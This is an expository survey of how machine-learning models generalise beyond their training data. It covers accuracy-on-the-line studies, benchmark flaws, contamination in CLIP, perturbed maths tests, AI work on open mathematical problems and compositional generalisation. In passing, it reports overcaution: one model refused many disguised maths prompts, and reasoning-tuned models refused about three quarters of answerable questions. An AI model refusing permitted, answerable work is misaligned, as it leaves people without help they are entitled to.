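### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained many models on the same data and plotted each one as a point, with its in-distribution accuracy on one axis and its out-of-distribution accuracy on the other. They used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of similar training examples, to the large neural networks of the time. On many pairs of test sets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). For 162 models tested on the later satellite images, R² was 0.984.

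Older theory only limited how far in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy could differ, based on how different the distributions were. Within that limit, models with equal in-distribution accuracy could have very different out-of-distribution accuracy. Plots of one accuracy against the other showed that models did lose accuracy out of distribution, but the loss was predictable because the models fell close to a line. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along that line.

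Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 and one of 84% becomes about 1. The scale stretches the ends of the range, so that going from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, covers about eleven times the distance of going from 50% to 51%. On ordinary axes the trend is less straight, because accuracy cannot pass 100%. The line has the form

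Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

On probit-scaled axes, a hypothetical line with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5 predicts 63% out-of-distribution accuracy for a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, 78% for one with 90%, and 87% for one with 95%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and each classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and moves their centres along a random direction. On the probit scale, each classifier's new accuracy is then very nearly α/γ times its old one. The random movement hardly matters because, with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary.

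This result holds only if the movement is unrelated to the classifier. It doesn't apply when a shortcut reverses, because the examples then move along a feature that the classifier has learned to use. The clouds must also keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this second requirement on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was independent for each pixel, but 0.93 when it had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

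Camelyon17 showed no clear linear relationship between accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals and accuracy on tissue from a new one. Among models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness, a term from earlier work by Rohan Taori and colleagues, is the amount by which a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what the line predicts:

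effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset)

Researchers fit the line only to models trained in the standard way on in-distribution data. On the invented line above, a model that scores 90% in-distribution and 82% out-of-distribution has an effective robustness of about 4 points. A model that scores 95% and 87% is more accurate on both test sets but has no effective robustness, because its out-of-distribution accuracy is what the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy.

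Effective robustness can be misleading on its own. Miller and colleagues note that a model which sometimes guesses at random will lie above the line. Suppose a ten-class model on the invented line scores 90% in distribution and 78% under shift, and someone replaces half its answers with random guesses. Its scores fall to 50% and 44%, but the line predicts only 31% under shift for a model that scores 50% in distribution. Its effective robustness has therefore risen by 13 points, although it is much less accurate on both test sets.

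Models trained on broader data sometimes score higher on a shifted test set than the usual trend predicts from their accuracy on the original one. ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between its original and remade test sets than models trained on it. Similar models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 followed the usual trend again. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original data, and the rest from the remade test set being harder for these models.

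### Why ordinary accuracy seemed to be enough

If the line holds, the model with the best ordinary score is also the best choice under the shift, and nobody needs a special method to improve performance there. Earlier studies also found that none of a range of robustness methods beat plain training on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the satellite images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reached a similar conclusion with DomainBed.

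A model that relies on a shortcut should gain accuracy in-distribution and lose it out-of-distribution, which would make the line relating the two accuracies slope downwards. Because the lines nearly always sloped upwards, many researchers concluded that harmful shortcuts were rare in practice.

Miller and colleagues argued that researchers should not work only on in-distribution accuracy. Some shifts show no linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and where there is a trend, they thought training on broader data might lift models above it.

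### Label noise can reverse the line

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which the line slopes downwards. They trained networks on versions of Coloured MNIST with different amounts of label noise until the networks fitted every training label. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better in-distribution also did better on the test images when there was little label noise, but did worse on them when there was more.

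The team then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the label. With clean labels, the two accuracies rose together. When the researchers corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and the models fitted all the noisy labels, the correlation turned negative. It stayed positive, though weaker, for models that did not fit all the noisy labels, whether because they stopped training early or for other reasons. In these experiments, the correlation turned negative only when the data had both a shortcut and wrong labels, and the models had memorised those labels.

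To memorise a mislabelled image, a network has to find something that distinguishes it from similar images with correct labels. It can use nuisance features, which are unrelated to the task. The network may give each of these features only a little weight, and their effects are small in familiar data. But a new environment may change many of these features at once.

Sanyal and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier's score for an example is at most 1 above its decision threshold, and every nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1. The new environment lowers each nuisance feature by 1 on average, with a random spread of 1. With ten such features, the score falls by 1 on average, just enough to cancel a margin of 1. With twenty, it falls by 2 on average, and the theorem implies that the chance of an error is at least 92%.

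More data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The satellite experiment used far more noise than a carefully labelled dataset would contain, so it shows that the relationship between the two accuracies can reverse but gives little evidence of how often it does.

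### Benchmarks that lack the shift they are meant to test

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, explain the upward-sloping lines differently. They argue that most popular benchmarks are misspecified, because the shortcuts in their training data still work, or do little harm, in their test data. A model that relies on every correlation it can find will therefore do well on both.

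An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a benchmark to be reliable, the correlation between the shortcut and the label must reverse out-of-distribution, or the shortcut's signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. When either happens, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are no longer strongly positively correlated.

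A simplified version of Coloured MNIST illustrates how weak is weak enough. As before, shape is right 75% of the time everywhere and colour 85% of the time in training, but colour is now right a share q of the time in the test. A model that follows colour on a randomly chosen fraction t of the images, and shape on the rest, has these accuracies:

- in-distribution: 0.75 + 0.10t
- out-of-distribution: 0.75 + (q − 0.75)t

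If q is 0.80, colour is less reliable after the shift but still more reliable than shape, whose reliability is 0.75. Accuracy therefore rises with t on both test sets, so the benchmark would give higher scores to models that rely more on the shortcut it was meant to detect. Relying on colour lowers accuracy under the shift only if q is below 0.75.

Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading datasets and found that most still showed "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They recommend looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

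An upward-sloping line cannot show that models are free of shortcuts, because the line also appears when shortcuts keep working. A benchmark with such a line still predicts performance quite well wherever the same shortcuts work, which may include a hospital with similar equipment and habits. If researchers kept only the benchmarks without such a line, they would find that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide partly because they had chosen the tests that way.

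### Subsets where better models do worse

A benchmark can also contain broken shortcuts that its average score hides. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for them. It works in four steps:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same in-distribution data, and measure each model's in-distribution accuracy.
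2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset in each dataset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column uses rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers. Camelyon17 appears twice because the researchers tested two hospitals separately.

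| Out-of-distribution data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another institution | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
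| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches instead of photographs (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In the most striking result, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays (a correlation of −0.60, according to a plot in the paper), but including the other 16,433 made the overall correlation strongly positive. Smaller subsets had even stronger negative correlations, such as −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays.

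The results for hospital 5 and the sketches are doubtful because their ordinary correlations are negative but their rank correlations are positive. A minority of unusual models may be producing the negative correlations. The results for the X-rays and the online comments hold on both measures.

Salaudeen and colleagues checked in several ways whether the search was so flexible that it would find a reversed subset in almost any data. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, with 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays. Small subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong mostly had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The X-ray reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the final measurement used different families of network designs, which suggests that it comes from the data and not from quirks of particular models.

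It is less certain that shortcuts are the cause, because the X-ray datasets came with different labelling guidelines. Where labels at the new institution contradict the rule that held in training, a model that learned the rule well will be marked wrong more often than one that learned it badly. This concept shift could produce some of the same pattern.

The evidence that the examples in a subset have something in common is strongest for the X-rays. Patients with no abnormal finding made up almost the same share of the subset (39%) as of the full set (38%), but one category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68% against 61%). The wildlife camera subset contained partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the examples left out looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. When the researchers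 asked AI models to describe what set other subsets apart, the answers were inconsistent.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on these datasets. The reversal disappeared, and correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data. The models they did train, up to GPT-2 for text, are all small by the standards of late 2026.

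### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* and found that methods that do well on one benchmark often don't do well on others. This suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure resistance to shortcuts. For example, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the shortcut is the background, but the second worst on NICO++, which shows objects against varied backgrounds.

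They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Plain training must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar problems must rank methods similarly. To measure similarity, they trained a network in the plain way and again with extra weight on small groups, then compared the two on the worst group:

K = log [ probability of the correct labels under the reweighted network / probability of the correct labels under the plain network ]

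A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so NICO++ seems to be hard for other reasons. One benchmark based on ImageNet backgrounds failed all three requirements. Plain training did about equally well on all its groups, so a special method had nothing to fix.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests a related reason for the disagreement. In Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the shortcut is simple and changes a lot between groups, which suits methods that use group labels. Many DomainBed datasets have subtler shifts spread over many features, which gives these methods less signal to use.

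Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the new problem. When they compared this with choosing by average score, it gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets. The gains were mostly small. For example, worst-group accuracy on photographs of household objects from around the world rose from 58.65% to 59.25%. On one dataset, the method chosen this way scored almost eight points lower than the one chosen by its average over the valid benchmarks.

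### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labelled data from a new setting are often missing, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. One method uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracy in the new setting is linearly related to their accuracy in the original setting, agreement between pairs of neural networks also follows a line across the two settings. The paper compares the slopes of these lines. If the lines nearly coincide, researchers can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line to estimate accuracy in the new setting.

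Suppose two models agree on 88% of in-distribution inputs and 75% of out-of-distribution inputs, and another pair agrees on 80% and 63%. On the probit scale, both pairs lie roughly on a line with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5. A model with a measured in-distribution accuracy of 90% should then be about 78% accurate out of distribution.

The method fails if models make the same mistakes. Two networks that classify Coloured MNIST only by colour agree on every image in every environment, so their agreement doesn't change when their accuracy falls from 85% to 10%.

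Yu and colleagues tested ten ways of predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 out-of-distribution datasets. For each dataset they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, and called a method effective if the correlation was above 0.7. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Its correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.859 on the satellite images, but 0.508 on iWildCam and −0.637 on Camelyon17. On Camelyon17, choosing the model with the highest predicted accuracy would have tended to pick one that performed poorly.

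At most one of the ten methods was effective on each of Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert (a set of chest X-rays), where the test set was a group for which the shortcut is misleading. Yu and colleagues suggest that models make wrong predictions with high confidence on such groups, such as classifying blond men as not blond. To check whether small groups are hard to predict in general, they split PACS by type of object, which involves no strong shortcut. Five of the methods then had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across the seven types. This suggests that the shortcut, rather than the splitting, caused the failure.

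A high rank correlation means only that the method puts models in roughly the right order, and even the best model may be too inaccurate to use.

### What a good benchmark score licenses

A good score on a held-out environment is direct evidence of how well a model performs in that environment. If models' accuracy under a shift rises linearly with their in-distribution accuracy, it is also reasonable to choose between similarly trained models by their in-distribution scores, and to expect the same relationship under similar shifts. For example, CIFAR-10 models followed a linear trend on four different test sets of ordinary photographs. But this expectation does not extend to a new setting that breaks a correlation the benchmark left intact, even if the two shifts look similar.

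*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a classifier that learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Suppose that two hospitals each have 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and 800 of them show a tube. A classifier that recognises only tubes will detect 80% of the cases at both hospitals, and a version that missed faint tubes would score lower at both. Yet either version would miss the 200 patients at each hospital who have no tube and are still waiting for a diagnosis.

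Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, but only if someone had recorded which X-rays show a tube. Average accuracy at a third or fourth hospital would not reveal it if doctors there also treat most patients before the X-ray.

A small labelled sample of the relevant cases can predict performance in a specific use better than a large benchmark. With 200 X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, for example, a hospital could measure a detection rate of 80% to within about six percentage points. A classifier that relied only on the chest tubes used for treatment would detect none of these cases.

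## Whether a test is new to a model trained on the web

It was fairly easy to judge whether a test set was out-of-distribution when models were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, nearly all of them photographs. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of object, was clearly out-of-distribution for those models. It may not be for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, because the web contains many drawings.

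Data contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. Two experiments on the same model showed that deleting the copies fixes only part of the problem.

### What CLIP had already seen

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on captioned pictures. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. It can therefore classify the pictures in ImageNet tests without training on ImageNet. CLIP models are far more accurate on drawings than the usual link between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy predicts.

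Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, asked whether CLIP generalises well because the web contains pictures very similar to the test pictures. In LAION, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web, they found near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the drawings that resembled nothing in its training data and up to 69% of those with a copy there.

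To find out how much the similar pictures mattered, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again. For each test drawing, they deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet picture, so the remaining data were no closer to the test than ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million pictures. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% or so expected of a network trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers concluded that close matches explained little of CLIP's advantage, and that it had probably learned more general features because its training data were large and varied.

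A year later, some of the same researchers tested that explanation and largely rejected it (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They removed whole styles instead of individual pictures. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, counting a picture as natural if it kept fine texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and clip art. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, using a threshold strict enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted as natural were natural. This left 57 million natural pictures. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles.

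The table compares CLIP models that each trained on 57 million pictures. The accuracies are averages over several cleaned test sets.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. Swapping 13 million renditions back in restored it and barely reduced accuracy on natural pictures, so the loss did not come from worse data in general. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, which suggests that more photographs would not close the gap.

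The two experiments got different results because they removed different images from the training data. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the 2023 method deletes the dog sketches that are closer to it than anything in ImageNet is, but keeps sketches of cats, chairs and violins. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions. CLIP could learn what sketches look like from those and what dogs look like from photographs. So the 2023 experiment tested CLIP on new pictures in a familiar style, while the 2024 experiment tested it on a new style.

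The photographs did help somewhat, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The model trained only on natural pictures also kept CLIP's full advantage on photographs taken from unusual angles or chosen to be difficult. But nobody removed unusual angles from its training data, so that advantage might also come from similar images in training.

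Someone who wants to classify sketches does not need to know how CLIP learned to do it, but how it learned matters for inputs that are not on the web, such as images from a newly released scanner.

### OODBench and models with secret training data

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on most commercial models, because the developers don't publish their training data. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the test items in *OODBench* differently, starting with photographs of everyday scenes and streets from four public datasets in which people had already labelled the objects. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, scored how well each label matched its picture. A model flagged a label if its score was below 0.05 or if another label scored higher. Labels that both models flagged went into a hard set, and labels that only one flagged went into an easier set.

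In the main test, a model must say whether a picture contains a given object, and also whether it does not, so it cannot score well by always saying yes. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly on ordinary items, 73% on the easier set and 65% on the hard set. All ten models did worse on the hard set than on ordinary items, most of them by 20 to 30 points. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Gemini's score on the hard set from 64% to 73%, but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary items from 92% to 78%.

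This is weak evidence about novelty, because the selection method picks out difficult items. The paper's definition covers objects that are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form. A small, half-hidden bicycle is hard to spot however many bicycles a model has seen. Lin and colleagues do report that nearly all of the 50 open models they checked had very little similar material in their training data. For closed models, their evidence is the drop in accuracy, which difficult but familiar pictures would also produce. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores don't show how well the best current ones would do.

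### Changing the numbers or the wording

Language models have the same problem, since popular test questions and their answers circulate on the web. One remedy is to change a known question so that a memorised answer no longer helps.

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) does this with 100 grade-school maths problems, changing details such as names and numbers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports some of the early results. Adding one clause cut the accuracy of models at the time by up to 65%, and in another 2024 study, reordering the premises cut it by more than 30%. Many people took such results to mean that language models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

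Stronger models have since become much harder to disrupt in this way. When the 2026 paper made several kinds of change to the same 100 problems, the stronger models mostly handled new wording and formats well. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, performed drastically worse when the problems included irrelevant material.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, used harder problems and stranger disguises. They took questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and disguised them in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or mixing two problems word by word. One disguise swapped words for their opposites, so that "most" meant "least". The prompt always explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. Claude 4.6 Opus refused to answer many of the prompts, so its lower score doesn't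 show whether it could do the mathematics. Open models lost up to 54% on average, and some failed completely on particular disguises.

Some of that loss may come from the length of the work rather than from unfamiliar text, because a model has to undo the disguise before it can start on the mathematics. The open models also got worse at ordinary, undisguised problems when they had to solve several others first in the same prompt.

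Other results from 2026 are less favourable to the strongest models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by almost 15 percentage points on average when it reasoned at length before answering, the largest drop among the leading models tested. This result may differ from those with reversible disguises partly because random typing errors can destroy information. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also lists competition problems on which leading models lose accuracy after a change that leaves the answer the same. These are examples of successful disruption, so they don't show how often such changes reduce accuracy.

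Letting a model write and run code does not seem to help much. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method that turns each problem into a program was the least robust of those it tested on GSM-Symbolic. If the model misreads the problem, its program will do the wrong calculation even if it runs without error.

These tests can easily overcount failures. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a "flip" whenever a model answers the original question correctly and the altered one incorrectly. Suppose a model gets 90% of each version right and its mistakes are scattered at random. It will flip on 9% of the pairs (0.9 × 0.1), but it will also go from wrong to right on another 9%, so its overall accuracy stays the same.

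A model that passes has handled only limited novelty. The new numbers stop it from recalling a particular answer, but the type of problem is still familiar, much as the 2023 CLIP experiment removed near-copies but left images in the same style. The AIME problems in Golikov and colleagues' test are from 2024 and 2025, so the 2026 models may have trained on the originals.

### Changing the rules

A counterfactual task, such as addition in base nine, keeps the form of a familiar task but changes one of its rules. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic, but 100 in base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine. A model that has learned only ordinary arithmetic will answer 89. The test is useful because the familiar pattern leads to a specific wrong answer, so familiarity can't easily explain a correct one.

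Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, applied the idea to language. To test a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, on which language models only reproduce superficial regularities such as which words tend to occur together, they described invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in real text. They gave the models no examples to copy. They ran each rule 50 times on each of five set-ups, including GPT-4o, a Qwen model with and without step-by-step thinking, and a Llama model not trained to follow instructions.

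Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied a lot between models, and familiar phrasing still strongly influenced what they wrote. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show only that such rule-following exists. A few clear successes are enough for that, and they count against the strong parrot view, but they don't show how reliable the ability is. Current leading models should find such tasks easier, since the best 2026 models mostly handled Golikov and colleagues' swapped meanings, a mild case of the same thing.

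### Questions written after training

The third remedy is to use material that did not exist when the model was trained. This guarantees that the exact text is new, but it can test the wrong thing. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared questions about the news of 2023, which the models could have learned about, with questions about August to December 2025, which they could not. A model can't use reasoning to work out the result of an election it hasn't heard of, so a good model should say that it doesn't know the answers to the later questions. Models that developers had fine-tuned on written-out reasoning refused 77% of the later questions, but they also refused 74% of the earlier ones, so the high refusal rate on the later questions is not good evidence that they recognised what they didn't know.

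A test of skill needs new questions whose answers can be worked out. In February 2026, mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research questions from different areas of mathematics, chosen because they were unlikely to be in any training data. Entrants had a week to solve them. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers to a second set of ten. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven of those problems got a passing grade across four AI systems.

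Such a test is new only once. After the questions and answers are public, later models may train on them.

### Open mathematical problems

Open problems are the cleanest tests of this kind, provided that they really are open, because a solution nobody has found cannot be in the training data. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the website listing them used "open" to mean only that its owner did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers.

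In 2026, AI models solved problems that no one had solved before. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as simple to explain and mathematically deep. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how others soon confirmed it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

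The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) notes that about 42% of the main results are proved in Lean. OpenAI has said some of the rest could contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts after a significant error was found.

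One proof is enough to show that a model can solve new problems, but estimating how often it can requires knowing the failures too. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family stands for one problem, it made progress on about 9% of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model did not solve. OpenAI also chose the problems, and a different selection could have given a very different rate.

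Lists of open problems compiled by other people avoid this difficulty. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR (2026) looked at several well-known lists and found that, by mid-August, three of the problems had been solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR calls this a crude measure, and the count predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on some of the lists.

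### New answers, new methods and new kinds of problem

These solutions are new. No model could have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. In some cases, though, a model may have drawn on unpublished work. Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas for its solution in September. OpenAI denied the accusation.

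It is harder to tell how many of the methods are new. Lean checks whether a proof is correct but doesn't show where its ideas came from. In the newsletter *The AI Architect*, mvidmar reports that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University recognised an uncited argument from his own 2016 paper in an AI-generated proof about sphere packing. Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, made a similar complaint about a result in group theory. The theorems are still new, since mathematicians also build most of their own proofs from known arguments. But these cases suggest that parts of some proofs were in the training data, and that the model's contribution was finding that they applied.

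Most of these problems take a familiar form, in which someone states a precise question and a proof or a counterexample settles it. The mathematical literature contains an enormous number of examples, and the most-discussed open problems come with decades of partial results. The models were in the same position as CLIP in the 2023 experiment in this respect, because their training data lacked the answer but still contained plenty of other work in the same style. This doesn't mean the problems were easy, since they had defeated the best mathematicians for decades.

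Some of the questions may also have been new. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model also helped choose which questions were worth asking, a skill that mathematicians attribute to taste.

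Physics is a less familiar kind of test, because a theory can be consistent and still be false, so experiments are needed to show that it is true. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have not solved this problem either, so one failed attempt is little evidence of a general limit.

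## New combinations of known parts and longer problems

Most new problems have familiar parts. The proofs that AI models found in 2026 draw on many known results, and a new sentence usually contains only known words. Compositional generalisation is a system's ability to handle new combinations of parts it has seen in other combinations. Researchers often test length separately, because a system may handle new combinations of the usual length and still fail on longer ones.

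### Systematicity and the SCAN commands

In their classic paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property of thought systematicity. If the mind builds thoughts from reusable symbols according to rules, it will be systematic, because the same symbols and rules produce both thoughts. A neural network might also handle both sentences, but one could just as well be built to handle only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that describing the mind as a neural network does not explain why human thought is systematic. Their argument leaves open whether training can make a network systematic.

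Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a test of this in 2018, called SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. In its best-known split, the verb "jump" appears in training only on its own, while other verbs appear with all the modifiers:

- Training: "walk twice" → WALK WALK
- Training: "look opposite left" → TURN-LEFT TURN-LEFT LOOK
- Training: "jump" → JUMP
- Test: "jump twice" → JUMP JUMP
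- Test: "jump opposite left" → TURN-LEFT TURN-LEFT JUMP

A person who knows what "twice" means can understand "jump twice" after hearing "jump" only once. The recurrent networks of the time got nearly everything right when the test commands were a random sample, but only about 1% right on the "jump" split. In another split, the networks were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, and the best network scored about 21%.

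In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network must translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some tests put a known word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and an object in the test. Other tests put a known structure in a new role. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Transformers did well on many of the word tests but failed almost completely on the structure tests.

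*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) describes a training method that Lake and Baroni later found worked much better on new word combinations. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network saw a few worked examples and had to translate new commands. Word meanings changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from the examples and recombine them instead of relying on memorised meanings. Its error rate on the "jump" split fell below 1%. On a separate test with made-up words, it gave the answer the rules required about as often as people did, roughly 80% of the time. But it still got every item wrong when SCAN sequences were longer than in training or when COGS sentences had new structures.

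So a standard network can become systematic, at least for words. This doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the training produced the systematicity and the architecture did not guarantee it.

### What kind of variety helps

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that the datasets made new structures so much harder than new words. COGS has many nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase, so a network gets plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable and very little that noun phrases are.

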